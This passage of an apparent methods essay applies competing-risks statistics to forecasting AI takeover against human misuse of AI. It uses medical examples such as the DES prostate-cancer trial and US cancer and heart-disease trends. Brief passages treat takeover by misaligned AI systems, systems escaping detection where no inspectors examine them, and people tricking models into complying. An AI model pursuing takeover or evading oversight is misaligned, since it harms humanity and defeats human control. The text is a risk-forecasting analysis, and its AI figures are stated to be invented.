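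Comparing hazards instead of risks would not solve this problem. Allison recommends cause-specific hazards for estimating causal effects, but Young and colleagues object that a hazard describes only the people still alive, and the treatment may have affected who survived. A drug that killed frail patients in its first year would leave a hardier group, whose death rate in the second year could be low even if the drug helped no one.

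The direct effect under elimination of competing events is the difference the treatment would make if nobody could die of anything else. It equals N₁(t) − N₀(t), the net risk with DES minus the net risk with placebo. Young and colleagues estimated a five-year reduction of 3 percentage points, with an interval from a 19-point reduction to a 14-point increase. A second estimation method gave a reduction of 1 point.

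Randomisation is not enough to justify this estimate, since nobody randomly assigned the deaths from other causes. The calculation needs three further assumptions:

- Among patients with the same treatment and the same measured history, those who die of other causes must be no more or less prone to prostate cancer death than those who don't. An unmeasured common cause of the two kinds of death breaks this assumption.
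- Some patients with each kind of history must escape the competing event, so that there is someone to represent those who didn't. Young and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with infections caught in hospital, where going home is a competing event. Patients who have fully recovered almost always go home, so hardly any remain to show how many infections they would have caught by staying.
- The intervention that eliminates the competing event must be well defined. No known treatment prevents every death except those from prostate cancer, so no trial could ever check the estimate.

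The trial had measured age, daily activity, haemoglobin and any history of cardiovascular disease at the start. Young and colleagues consider it a particularly strong assumption that these were enough to account for the common causes. In *Proximal Survival Analysis to Handle Dependent Right Censoring*, Ying (2022) calls this kind of assumption unreasonable for competing events, because measured characteristics are usually imperfect proxies for a patient's underlying health. When Allison added an unobserved common cause of two competing events to his simulations, his estimate of an effect whose true size was 0.50 fell from 0.49 to 0.35.

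### Separable effects

Scientists can agree on all of a drug's total effects and still disagree about how it works. In an example from *Estimation of separable direct and indirect effects in continuous time* (2020), two scientists know how a treatment changes the incidence of both death and kidney disease, but they can't agree on whether it protects the kidneys, because patients might be dying before their kidneys fail.

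*Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (Stensrud, Young and colleagues, 2019) divides the treatment into two hypothetical parts. One part of DES suppresses testosterone and affects prostate cancer, while the other promotes clotting and affects deaths from other causes. A drug with only the first part is easy to imagine, and similar treatments exist. Doctors can stop testosterone production with other hormone drugs or by removing the testicles, and neither raises cardiovascular risk the way oestrogen does.

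Let R(y, d) be the risk of dying of prostate cancer, where y is 1 if the patient receives the part that acts on prostate cancer and d is 1 if he receives the part that acts on other deaths. The total effect then splits into two:

R(1, 1) − R(0, 0) = [R(1, 0) − R(0, 0)] + [R(1, 1) − R(1, 0)].

The first bracket is the separable direct effect, the change due to the part that acts on prostate cancer. The second is the separable indirect effect, which arises because men who die of other causes can't die of prostate cancer.

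The trial shows R(1, 1) and R(0, 0), but nobody in it took the imaginary drug. Stensrud and colleagues estimate R(1, 0) by combining the prostate cancer hazard from the DES group with the hazard of other deaths from the placebo group. For patients with the same measured characteristics, the calculation in continuous time is

R(1, 0) = ∫₀ᵗ h_Y¹(u) exp(−∫₀ᵘ [h_Y¹(v) + h_D⁰(v)] dv) du,

where h_Y¹ is the hazard of prostate cancer death on DES and h_D⁰ is the hazard of other deaths on placebo. They then average over the different kinds of patient. At three years the estimated risk was 21% on placebo, 14% on DES and 15% on the imaginary drug. The direct effect was therefore a reduction of 6 points and the indirect effect a reduction of 1 point, so DES seems to have worked almost entirely by suppressing testosterone.

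This result looks more favourable to DES than the five-year results, where Young and colleagues thought the drug's apparent benefit might be due to its effect on other deaths, but the two results are for different times and use different comparisons. The direct effect under elimination is the drug's effect if nobody died of other causes, while the separable direct effect is its effect if those deaths stayed at the rate seen on placebo. With about 125 men in each group, the intervals are also too wide for the two results to conflict.

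For separable effects, the treatment must really have two such parts, each acting on one event without directly affecting the other. Among patients with the same measured characteristics who are still alive, the hazard of prostate cancer death must not depend on whether they received the clotting part, and the hazard of other deaths must not depend on whether they received the testosterone part. An unmeasured cause of both kinds of death, such as smoking in a trial that did not record it, violates these conditions, as well as those for the direct effect under elimination. The conditions can still hold if an unmeasured cause affects only one kind of death.

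The advantage is that researchers could test the answer in a trial with four groups, where one receives both parts of the treatment, one receives neither, and the other two each receive a different part. Some treatments are hard to split even hypothetically. Statins may reduce both dementia and cardiovascular death by lowering cholesterol, and to separate these effects Stensrud and colleagues had to imagine a surgical implant that carries cholesterol past the small vessels of the brain. They think describing such a device can still clarify what people mean when they claim that statins protect against dementia.

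### Three ways to make misuse absent

For AI, specifying the mechanism means saying what would prevent misuse. Governments could restrict access to strong models, developers could make models refuse harmful requests, or everyone could stop developing stronger systems. We can suppose that each policy prevents every misuse catastrophe by the date, although no real policy would be that thorough, because people can trick a model into complying or steal it, and a laboratory's own staff can misuse it.

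The table gives hypothetical numbers of takeovers under each policy. It sorts the 100 worlds by what would have happened without the policy.

| Hypothetical policy | Takeovers in the 10 takeover-first worlds | Takeovers in the 20 misuse-first worlds | Takeovers in the 70 worlds with neither | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models refuse harmful requests | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15% |
| Restricted access, with outside inspectors | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9% |
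| Restricted access, without outside inspectors | 10 | 9 | 14 | 33% |
| Halt to development | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2% |

The first row covers the case where refusals stop misuse and change nothing else. Developers build the same systems at the same speed, so every takeover still happens on its original date. The result is the net risk with a missing fraction q of 25%. The result would be different if training a model to refuse people's requests also changed what the model does on its own initiative.

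Restricting access could raise or lower the risk of takeover. If only a few laboratories have such models and inspectors watch them closely, someone may notice a misaligned system in time. Without inspectors, the laboratories may hand more of their work to systems that no outsider has examined, and takeovers could then happen in worlds that would otherwise have been safe. "Restricted access" is therefore still too vague to give a single risk estimate.

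A halt to development prevents misuse because the systems that people would have misused are never built, and these are largely the same systems that could have taken over. The two remaining takeovers in the table come from secret projects.

The risk is below 10% under two of these policies and above 30% under one, although net risk must lie between those figures. Those limits apply only if takeovers would happen on their original dates, and a policy that changes how people develop AI can change those dates. Even someone who knew the true value of q would not know the takeover risk under a policy that affects takeover directly.

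Splitting a policy into two parts, as Stensrud and colleagues do with DES, shows where its effect comes from. Restricted access without inspectors raises the risk that takeover comes first from 10% to 33%. Preventing misuse alone would have raised it to 15%, because misuse would no longer pre-empt five takeovers. The other 18 points come from the change in how laboratories develop AI. With inspectors, the risk falls by only 1 point, from 10% to 9%, because preventing misuse still raises it by 5 points but better oversight lowers it by 6. A forecaster who saw only the total effect might wrongly conclude that the policy hardly affects takeover.

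Some of these policies are easier to split than others. A separate program that screens users' requests before they reach the model could block misuse without changing the model, much as other hormone treatments lower testosterone without causing clots. A halt to development is harder to split because it affects both risks by preventing the same systems from being built, as statins affect both dementia and death through cholesterol. Restricting access raises a further problem if it gives a few companies enough power to weaken governments, since weak governments could make both catastrophes more likely. The original definition of separable effects assumed that neither part of a treatment affects a common cause of both outcomes. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) extends the definition to cases where this assumption fails,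 but the effects of the two parts then can't always be interpreted as direct and indirect effects.

The total effect can describe a more realistic policy that prevents only some misuse. Suppose refusals stop misuse in 16 of the 20 misuse-first worlds, and takeover follows by the date in 4 of those 16. Takeover now comes first in 14 worlds instead of 10, although no world has become more prone to it. Misuse comes first in 4 worlds instead of 20, and the total risk falls from 30% to 18%. Someone who looked only at the policy's effect on takeover would think it had made things worse.

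All these numbers are invented, and estimating real ones would be harder than in medicine. Researchers can measure haemoglobin in hundreds of patients and assign treatments at random, but they can't run a randomised trial with only one civilisation. In the example with 40 fragile worlds, setting the misuse hazard to zero in the formula for R(1, 0) gives the correct net risk only if the forecaster can tell the fragile worlds from the safe ones. Stating the policy makes the question clear enough to debate, but the answer still depends on judgements about how laboratories, governments and AI systems would respond.

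"Misuse absent takeover" needs a stated policy for the same reasons. A halt to development would prevent most misuse as well as takeover. A technique that made AI systems reliably obey whoever runs them could also prevent takeover, but would leave people with powerful, obedient systems to misuse. Misuse might then happen in some of the 70 worlds where neither catastrophe would otherwise have happened.

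## Reporting the range that the data allow

A forecaster who can't defend any assumption about how takeover and misuse are related can still bound the net risk of each. The data are consistent with many values but not all, and she can report the full range of consistent values instead of choosing one. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025) calls these values the identified set, which includes the true value.

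Analysts who make different assumptions about the same record will still agree on this range, and anyone who wants a narrower range has to say which assumption produces it.

### Peterson's bounds

Peterson (1976), in *Bounds for a joint distribution function with fixed sub-distribution functions*, derived the limits two years before he joined Prentice and Kalbfleisch in criticising latent failure times. They follow from the formula for net risk, C_T(t) + q(t) × C_M(t), because the missing fraction q must lie between 0 and 1:

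C_T(t) ≤ N_T(t) ≤ C_T(t) + C_M(t).

The lower limit, where q is 0, is takeover's own cumulative incidence. The upper limit, where q is 1, is the total incidence of all causes combined.

In the 100 worlds, the risk of takeover would be between 10% and 30% if misuse were impossible, and the risk of misuse would be between 20% and 30% if takeover were impossible. Any value in one range is compatible with any value in the other, so the net risk could be 30% for takeover and 20% for misuse. The record therefore does not determine which net risk is larger, even though misuse comes first twice as often.

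Now suppose that misuse comes first in only 2 worlds, takeover still comes first in 10, and 88 have neither.

| Takeover first | Misuse first | Takeover absent misuse | Misuse absent takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 worlds | 20 worlds | 10–30% | 20–30% |
| 10 worlds | 2 worlds | 10–12% | 2–12% |

The width of each range equals the cumulative incidence of the rival cause. Because misuse is so rare here, the range for takeover is narrow, and a forecaster could quote any figure from 10% to 12% without being far wrong. The net risk of misuse is much more uncertain relative to its size, since it could be as high as six times the cumulative incidence of misuse.

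In the Danish registry data, 23.5% of patients had a cardiovascular event first and 48% died of something else. The net cardiovascular risk could therefore be anywhere from 23.5% to about 72%. This range can only widen or stay the same over time. It would have been narrower after one year than after ten, because fewer patients would have died of other causes by then.

### Possible values and impossible curves

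Peterson's bounds are "pointwise sharp". For any single date and any value within the range, some pair of latent times has that net risk on that date and also produces the record. Without further assumptions, nobody can improve on the bounds for that date. (Peterson's proof needs failures that are spread smoothly over time. Bedford and Meilijson corrected the upper limit for cases where many failures can happen at the same instant.)

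Martin Crowder noticed that a curve of net risk can stay between the bounds on every date and still be impossible. Suppose that halfway to the final date, takeover has come first in 5 of the 100 worlds and misuse in 10. The net risk of takeover is then between 5% and 15% at the halfway date, and between 10% and 30% at the final date. Estimates of 14% and 16% are each within these bounds, but they are incompatible. If the net risk is 14% at the halfway date, takeover would already have happened in 9 of the misuse-first worlds without the misuse. Adding those 9 to the 10 worlds where takeover came first by the final date gives a final net risk of at least 19%.

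Crowder's requirement, that the gap between net risk and cumulative incidence never shrinks, is almost enough to separate possible curves from impossible ones. Bedford and Meilijson found that he had missed a complication at the upper limit. For the net risk to equal the total incidence on every date, a takeover would have to strike at the same moment as each misuse catastrophe, so neither would come first. A curve can therefore reach the upper limit on a particular date but can't stay there while misuse catastrophes are still occurring. It can come very close if takeovers follow a day later, and Bedford and Meilijson say that most practical applications can ignore the complication.

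Crowder's requirement doesn't narrow the range for a single date, but it can help an analyst who knows something about the shape of the curve. Bedford and Meilijson give an example in which machines fail at a constant rate of 1 per year, and an inspector scraps every machine that would have failed within its first year. The analyst knows that the rate is constant, but doesn't know its value or how the inspector chose which machines to scrap. Peterson's bounds alone allow any rate from about 0.14 to 1. Just after the first year, machines fail at a rate of 0.37 of the original batch per year. A constant failure rate of λ would produce λe^(−λ) at that age, which reaches 0.37 only when λ is 1. The other rates would require the gap to shrink, so the analyst can rule them out.

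### Limiting the strength of dependence

Few people would think every value between Peterson's bounds is equally plausible. At the lower bound, the worlds lost to misuse would never have had a takeover, and at the upper bound, every one of them was about to have one. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, narrow the range by limiting how much the lost cases can differ from the rest.

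Consider all the worlds where takeover's latent time has not yet arrived at time t. Misuse has already struck some of them, and the others are intact. Slud and Rubinstein define ρ(t) as the takeover hazard in the first group divided by the takeover hazard in the second. If B(t) = 1 − N_T(t) is the probability that takeover's latent time falls after t, then S(t) of the worlds are intact and B(t) − S(t) are lost to misuse but not yet due for a takeover. Hence

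−B′(t) = h_T(t) × [S(t) + ρ(t) × (B(t) − S(t))].

The record gives h_T and S, so any assumed ρ yields a single curve of net risk. Setting ρ to 1 gives the same curve as assuming independence. Setting it to 0 gives Peterson's lower limit, and letting it grow without bound gives his upper limit. An analyst who assumes only that ρ stays between two values gets a range within Peterson's limits.

Slud and Rubinstein tried this on 167 men with advanced prostate cancer, of whom 113 died of heart attacks and 54 of strokes or blood clots in the lungs. At 51 months, Peterson's bounds put the net risk of a fatal heart attack between 57% and 83%. If the men who died of other causes would otherwise have had between half and twice the heart attack hazard of the men still alive, the range narrows to 64% to 74%. Assuming independence gives an estimate of 69%.

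The limits on ρ must come from outside the record. Slud and Rubinstein suggest comparing the known risk factors of patients who were lost with those of patients who remained. In their data, adjusting for eight characteristics such as age and blood pressure changed the estimated survival by less than one percentage point. That is mildly reassuring, but they chose these data because they thought the causes could plausibly be dependent even among patients with the same characteristics.

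Suppose that in the 100 worlds the misuse hazard is always twice the takeover hazard and ρ stays between one half and 2. The net risk of takeover is then between 10.6% and 12.3%, a small part of the original 20-point range. The earlier example with 40 fragile worlds exceeds the limit of 2. All the worlds lost to misuse in that example are fragile, while only 40% of the intact worlds are fragile at the start and 10 of 70 at the end. The ratio ρ therefore rises from 2.5 to 7, and the true net risk of 14.8% lies outside the narrowed range. A forecaster who suspects that a few underlying weaknesses account for most of the danger should allow a much larger ρ.

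### Cancer and heart disease in the United States

President Nixon declared war on cancer in 1971. Thirty years later, the age-adjusted death rate from cancer was about the same, while deaths from cardiovascular disease had fallen sharply. Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006), in *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, investigated whether progress against heart disease had hidden progress against cancer. Smoking and obesity contribute to both diseases, so the people saved by better heart care may have been unusually prone to cancer. Their later deaths from cancer would have kept the cancer death rate up even if prevention and treatment were improving.

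In a draft of the study, Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2004) combined census counts with death certificates from 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000 to calculate death rates by age, sex, race and cause for people over 45, whom they stopped following at age 80. To illustrate Peterson's bounds, they suppose that by age 60, 15% of people have died of cardiovascular disease and 10% of cancer. The share who would have survived to 60 if cancer were the only cause of death is then between 75% and 90%. The bounds they calculated from the actual data for 1970 and 2000 were too wide to show whether survival from cancer had improved or worsened.

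They therefore added the assumption that multiplying every latent time to cancer death in 1970 by the same factor, α, gives the times for a later year, and that another factor, β, does the same for cardiovascular death. An α of 1.10 means that people would take 10% longer to die of cancer. Within a year, the two latent times can be related in any way, but deaths from all other causes have to be independent of both.

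For each pair of factors, a computer searched for a joint distribution of latent times that would reproduce the death records of both years. This is a linear program in which the unknowns are probabilities and each recorded death rate gives an equation. The bounds are the lowest and highest factors among the pairs that fit best. The draft gives the following changes between 1970 and 2000 in the time until death from cancer.

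| Group | All cancers, assuming independence | All cancers, any dependence | Lung cancer, assuming independence | Lung cancer, any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | +6% | +13% to +15% | −3% | +18% |
| White women | +9% | +20% to +21% | −16% to −15% | +13% to +14% |
| Black men | 0 to +3% | +7% | −15% | +3% |
| Black women | 0 to +3% | +16% | −15% | −6% to −4% |

Without the independence assumption, the estimated progress against cancer at least doubles in every group. For lung cancer, an apparent worsening becomes an improvement in three of the four groups. Honoré and Lleras-Muney warn that the results for black Americans are less reliable, partly because of errors in the recorded ages.

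The estimates for cardiovascular disease barely depend on whether the analyst assumes independence. For white men, the increase is about 39% either way. Honoré and Lleras-Muney explain that cardiovascular disease was the largest cause of death, so deaths from other causes prevented relatively few cardiovascular deaths from being observed. They add that the possible bias is greatest for the smallest risks.

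The narrow ranges for cancer depend heavily on the multiplying factors. In the supplement to the published article, Honoré and Lleras-Muney keep the factor for cancer but drop the one for cardiovascular disease. The range for white men then runs from a 35% decrease to a 112% increase in the time until cancer death. Of the four groups, only white women have a range for 1970 to 2000 that excludes a decrease, and its lower end is 0.2 percentage points above zero.

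The multiplying factors may not describe the data exactly, either. The supplement repeats the analysis for people over 40 and measures how far the best pair of factors is from fitting the records, with zero meaning a perfect fit. For white men between 1970 and 2000 the gap is 0.037, but a simulation of the main analysis suggested that chance would produce only about 0.0006. Errors in the records may explain the rest, or the factors may be too simple. In either case, the narrow range includes only the best-fitting factors and leaves out others that fit nearly as well. When Honoré and Lleras-Muney allowed a small tolerance for chance in the main analysis, the range for white men widened to between 11% and 25%.

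Kim (2023), in *Partially identifying competing risks models*, revisited the question using a different method of calculating bounds and a longer run of data, and found different patterns. The original study is therefore stronger evidence that assuming independence can mislead than for any particular rate of progress against cancer.

The supplement also estimates how survival would change if a disease disappeared. In 2000, about 76% of white men who had reached 45 could expect to live past 75. Without cancer, this share would have been between 79% and 85%, and without cardiovascular disease it would have been between 76% and 92%. The share would have stayed at 76% if all the men saved from cardiovascular disease had died of something else by 75. The range is wider for cardiovascular disease because it killed more people, and the records don't show what would have killed them later.

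### Objections to wide ranges

Slud and Rubinstein acknowledge that Peterson's bounds are generally too wide to be useful, which is one reason analysts usually assume independence. A government that asks about the risk of takeover and hears "between 10% and 30%" may feel it has learned little.

A forecaster who assumes independence and reports 11.2% instead does not remove the uncertainty. A reader who sees only that figure can't tell how much of it comes from the record and how much from the assumption.

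Even a wide range excludes some claims. Someone who accepts the counts of 10, 20 and 70 can't consistently put the net risk of takeover at 5% or 40%. The same check applies to the forum post that divided a 12% existential risk into 6% for loss of control and 6% for everything else. If each 6% is the chance that the cause comes first, each net risk is between 6% and 12%. The risk from loss of control could be 3% without the other dangers only if removing them also made loss of control less likely.

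The range also shows where more knowledge would help. If misuse comes first in only 2 worlds, studying the relation between the two risks can change the net risk of takeover by at most 2 percentage points, and the forecaster would do better to check the original 10%. If misuse comes first in 20, studying the relation can change the net risk by up to 20 points. Some decisions will still depend on where in the range the true value lies, and for those the forecaster has to add an assumption or make a judgement.

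Peterson's limits are exact only when the counts are known exactly. A forecaster who is sure that takeover comes first in 10 of 100 worlds, but thinks that misuse might come first in anywhere from 15 to 25, should report a range of 10% to 35%. If she is also unsure about the takeover count, the lower limit becomes uncertain too.

The bounds also assume that removing misuse leaves takeover's latent time unchanged, but each limit requires only half of this assumption. Takeover risk under a policy is at least 10% if the policy never prevents or delays a takeover, and at most 30% if it never causes one or brings one forward. Inspections that catch some misaligned systems and have no other effect on takeover would keep the upper limit valid but not the lower one. If a policy could delay takeover in some worlds and bring it forward in others, neither limit is guaranteed.

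## Adding assumptions or data that give a single answer

A range of 10% to 30% for takeover absent misuse may be too wide to settle a decision. To narrow it to one number, a forecaster must estimate how many of the 20 worlds where misuse came first would otherwise have had a takeover. She can assume a relation between the two risks, or look for data that show more than which failure came first. These methods differ in how much she must assume without evidence and in whether any observation could prove her wrong.

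### Independence

Most analysts assume independence, partly because the calculation is easy. In Bedford and Meilijson's toy example of ten lifetimes, three had failed by time 5, at times 2, 4.5 and 5, and four others had been interrupted, at 1, 1.5, 3.1 and 4.2. The Kaplan–Meier estimator takes the share of lifetimes under observation that survive each failure time and multiplies these shares together. Eight lifetimes were still under observation at time 2 and one failed, leaving 7/8. Five remained at time 4.5, leaving 4/5 after the next failure, and four remained at time 5, leaving 3/4. The product is 52.5%, so the estimated net risk by time 5 is 47.5%.

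The estimate implies that 1.75 of the four interrupted lifetimes, or 44%, would otherwise have ended in failure by time 5. The data fit any other share equally well.

Analysts often assume only that the causes are independent among people of the same age, sex and medical history. This is more plausible, but it still fails if an unmeasured factor affects more than one of the causes. Lo and Wilke (2022), in *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model*, simulated dependent causes and found that standard methods assuming independence gave substantially biased estimates.

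Tsiatis proved that any record of first failures is consistent with independence, so an analyst can't detect this bias from the record alone. In the 100 worlds, if the misuse hazard is always twice the takeover hazard, assuming independence gives a net takeover risk of 11.2%.

### A known copula

A forecaster who thinks the risks are dependent can specify the dependence, usually with a copula, a function that joins the separate distributions of two quantities into one joint distribution. If we rank the 100 worlds by the latent time of takeover, and again by the latent time of misuse, the copula is the joint distribution of the two ranks. It describes how far the worlds that come early in one ranking also come early in the other, but not how likely either catastrophe is by any date.

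*Identifiability and Estimation of Marginal Survival Functions for Dependent Competing Risks* (Zheng and Klein, 1996) showed that the record of first failures determines the net risks if the copula is known. Its estimator reduces to Kaplan–Meier when the latent times are independent.

The Clayton copula is a common choice because a single number, θ, sets the strength of dependence. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, is a more intuitive measure of that strength. For two worlds drawn at random, tau is the probability that the one with the earlier takeover time also has the earlier misuse time, minus the probability that it has the later one. A tau of 0.5 means that the same world has both earlier times in 75% of pairs. For the Clayton copula, tau equals θ/(θ + 2).

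Write s_T for the probability that takeover's latent time falls after the date, which is 1 − N_T, and s_M for the same probability for misuse. The Clayton copula connects them to S, the share of worlds still intact:

S^(−θ) − 1 = [s_T^(−θ) − 1] + [s_M^(−θ) − 1].

The record gives the left side, and the remaining problem is how to divide it between the two causes. In the general formula that Lo and Wilke use, each failure adds an amount to the term for its own cause. If takeover always makes up one third of the failures, its term is always one third of the total. Hence

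N_T = 1 − [1 + (S^(−θ) − 1)/3]^(−1/θ).

If tau is 0.5, θ is 2. With 70 of 100 worlds intact, the net probability of avoiding takeover is [1 + (0.7^(−2) − 1)/3]^(−1/2) = 0.862, so the net risk of takeover is 13.8%.

| Kendall's tau | θ | Takeover absent misuse | Missing fraction q | Misuse absent takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 0 (independence) | 0 | 11.2% | 6% | 21.2% |
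| 0.5 | 2 | 13.8% | 19% | 23.2% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 20.8% | 54% | 26.6% |
| 0.9 | 18 | 25.6% | 78% | 28.4% |

As tau approaches 1, both net risks approach 30%. The Clayton family therefore covers the whole of Peterson's range for takeover, and assuming a Clayton copula without a value for θ does not narrow that range. Choosing θ also fixes both net risks at once. With a tau of 0.5, the takeover risk is 13.8% and the misuse risk is 23.2%, although the record is compatible with a takeover risk of 13.8% and any misuse risk from 20% to 30%.

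The answer also depends on which family of copulas the forecaster picks. With takeover again making up a third of the failures and a tau of 0.5, the Gumbel copula, another common choice, gives a net takeover risk of 18.6%, almost five percentage points above the Clayton figure. As used here, the Clayton copula makes the dependence stronger among late failures than early ones, and the Gumbel copula does the reverse. Since 70 of the 100 worlds are still intact at the date, only the early failures affect the result. Even a forecaster who knew that tau was 0.5 would therefore also need to know when the dependence was strongest.

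The record doesn't determine either choice. Lo and Wilke cite a 2014 proof by Wang that models with different values of θ and different net risks can produce the same observations. Schwarz and colleagues consider assuming a known copula just as unrealistic as assuming independence. The method is most useful for showing how quickly the answer changes with the assumed dependence. The Clayton estimate stays within three percentage points of the independence estimate up to a tau of 0.5, and most of the increase comes above that. The earlier example with 40 fragile worlds, where the net takeover risk was 14.8%, corresponds to a Clayton tau of just under 0.6.

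An analyst who knows how one cause's net hazard changes over time can sometimes work out θ. Wang's 2021 result, which Lo and Wilke generalise, assumes that one cause has a constant net hazard, like a part that is as likely to fail when new as when old. The analyst calculates the net risk curve for each candidate θ, and only one θ gives a constant hazard for that cause. Suppose the total hazard in the 100 worlds is constant and takeover always makes up a third of it. Takeover's net hazard is then constant if θ is 0, but rises by about half before the date if θ is 2. An analyst who knew it was constant could therefore rule out a θ of 2.

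Lo and Wilke show that several other standard shapes also give a single answer, without any assumption about the shape of the rival risk. Data can refute the assumed copula and shape together, because there may be no θ that produces that shape. Finding such a θ is weaker evidence for the assumptions, since a different copula with a different shape may fit equally well. For takeover, nobody has good grounds to assume any particular shape. The hazard presumably changes as AI systems become more capable and as safeguards improve.

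### Measured differences between cases

The Cox and Tsiatis theorem applies to records that contain only dates and causes. In 1989 Heckman and Honoré showed, in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, that the data can give a single answer if they also include covariates, which are measured characteristics of each case. Suppose the causes are cancer and heart disease, and researchers know each person's blood pressure, weight and smoking habits. In the simplest version of the model, these characteristics multiply the net hazard of cancer by one factor and that of heart disease by another. Each factor stays the same at every age, and the remaining dependence between the two causes is the same for everyone.

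Heckman and Taber outline the proof, which recovers the unknowns in turn:

1. At the very start of follow-up nobody has died, so the people under observation are still the whole group. The ratio of cancer death rates between two groups at that moment gives the ratio of their cancer factors. Heart disease factors come from the same comparison.
2. At a fixed later age, researchers compare the share still alive across groups with every combination of factors. These shares trace out the dependence between the causes.
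3. Some groups have a heart disease factor close to zero. Almost nobody in them dies of heart disease, so their record shows how cancer would strike in its absence.

The last step shows how covariates can give a single answer when a longer record can't. If the characteristics vary enough, some people in the data face almost none of the competing risk, so their situation is close to the hypothetical world without it. This requirement is severe, because the proof needs factors that range from almost zero to arbitrarily large, in every combination. Its first step also relies on deaths at the very beginning, when few have happened. Lo and Wilke call this kind of identification weak and its conditions difficult to verify. Heckman and Taber themselves warn that identification has limited value, and they give an example of an identifiable model that no method can estimate consistently.

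*The identifiability of the mixed proportional hazards competing risks model* (Abbring and Van den Berg, 2003) relaxed the conditions for models where the causes are dependent only because people differ in unmeasured ways. It also covered data with several spells for each person. For example, a worker may be unemployed many times, and each spell may end in a new job or in giving up the search. Repeated spells help show how prone that person is to each outcome.

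Unmeasured differences between individuals are the most natural source of dependence. Van Baardewijk and colleagues propose to assume that these differences are the only source, so that each individual's own risks are independent. They regard this as much weaker than assuming independence for the whole group but still strong enough to solve the problem. It isn't strong enough when the data show only first failures, because the same data could come from 100 similar worlds or from a mixture of fragile and safe ones. A single answer requires further assumptions, such as a particular form for how measured characteristics affect each individual's hazards.

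Data could refute some of the covariate method's assumptions. If two groups begin with the same death rates from both causes, their factors must be equal, and their records must stay identical at every later age. The model is wrong if the records diverge, but even if they agree, the dependence could still vary between other groups.

### Changes that affect only one cause

Suppose a factory fits some of its machines with better bearings, some with surge protectors and some with both, choosing the machines at random. The bearings reduce only wear, and the surge protectors reduce only electrical faults. After five years, 37.8% of the machines with neither are still running, along with 46.8% of those with only one and 68.6% of those with both.

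If the two causes were independent, each improvement would multiply the share of machines still running by the same factor, with or without the other improvement. One improvement raises the share from 37.8% to 46.8%, a factor of 1.24, so two should raise it to about 58%, but the actual figure is much higher. Many of the machines that better bearings saved from wear must have soon stopped because of electrical faults, so fixing wear alone achieved little.

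With a Clayton copula, the strength of this dependence follows from one equation. Write π for the share still running in each group, with one digit for each improvement (0 if absent, 1 if present). Then

π₀₀^(−θ) + π₁₁^(−θ) = π₀₁^(−θ) + π₁₀^(−θ).

The two sides are equal only when θ is 2, where both are about 9.1, so tau is 0.5. Once the analyst knows θ, the causes of the breakdowns determine the net risks.

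Economists call the assumption behind this method an exclusion restriction, because it assumes that each change has no effect on one of the causes. *Identifiability and estimation of the competing risks model under exclusion restrictions* (Hiabu, Lo and Wilke, 2023) proves that two such restrictions identify θ when the copula belongs to a family like Clayton's and the covariates vary continuously. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of either risk. The method needs a lot of data. In 500 simulated samples of 100,000 cases each, with a true tau of 0.2, the middle 90% of the estimates ran from 0.206 to 0.236, which is precise but slightly too high. With fewer cases, the estimates became very noisy or more biased.

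Akhmedov (2026), in *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates*, adapted the method to categories, such as having or lacking a surge protector. He also worked out which observations the assumptions rule out. The same θ must balance the equation on every date, so a θ of 2 after five years and 6 after eight would contradict the assumptions. The breakdowns by cause must also fit. In his simulations, adding the causes often made an uninformative estimate informative when the changes had small effects. Very large effects caused a different problem, because they could eliminate one cause of failure from a group.

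A failed test doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The surge protectors might also reduce wear, the copula might belong to another family, or θ might differ between groups. This helps to explain why Akhmedov's results seem to disagree with *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (Shih, Lo and Wilke, 2026), which describes any restriction that identifies the model as non-testable. Akhmedov's results show that data can contradict a combination of restrictions, but an analyst can respond to a failed test by trying another copula or dropping an exclusion, depending on which assumption they trust less.

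Shih and colleagues study what exclusion restrictions can identify when the copula is completely unknown. If two covariates affect wear and neither affects electrical faults, their effects on overall survival share an unknown factor, which cancels when one effect is divided by the other. The data can then show, for example, that bearing quality matters twice as much for wear as lubrication does. This approach needs weaker assumptions, but it doesn't identify net risk, which here means how many machines would wear out if electrical faults disappeared.

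### Evidence about the second cause

The other diseases a patient had at death can show what might have killed them next. In *Gains in life expectancy after elimination of major causes of death*, Mackenbach, Kunst and colleagues (1999) looked for such diseases on 5,975 Dutch death certificates from 1990. They counted another disease as a competing cause if it was long-lasting, was not a complication of the disease that killed the patient, and could have led to death later. They found 46 competing causes per 100 deaths.

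These causes were least common among people who died of cancer or other tumours. For example, one category grouped various other diseases, of which diabetes and dementia were the most frequent. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of having a disease in that category were 2.5 times as high among people who died of cardiovascular disease as among those who died of tumours, and 4.6 times as high among those who died of respiratory disease.

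The conventional calculation assumes that people saved from a disease die of other causes at the average rate. Mackenbach and colleagues instead used the odds ratios to set a separate rate for people saved from each disease. The table shows how many years of life expectancy the Dutch would gain if each group of diseases disappeared.

| Disease removed | Men, conventional | Men, revised | Women, conventional | Women, revised |
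|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.38 | 3.38 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 4.93 | 4.02 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Respiratory disease | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

In the conventional calculation, ending cardiovascular disease adds over a year more to life expectancy than ending tumours does. In the revised calculation, the two gains are nearly equal, and the gain from ending respiratory disease falls by half. The figure for tumours does not change because Mackenbach and colleagues had no comparable information about living people. They could correct the differences between diseases but not the overall level of the gains, which is probably still too high.

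The certificates are also imperfect evidence, because doctors fill them in unevenly and the official guidelines discourage listing unrelated diseases. The revision assumes that if a disease is more common in one group of patients, deaths from it would be proportionally more common in that group. Researchers could test this assumption by following living patients with the same diseases.

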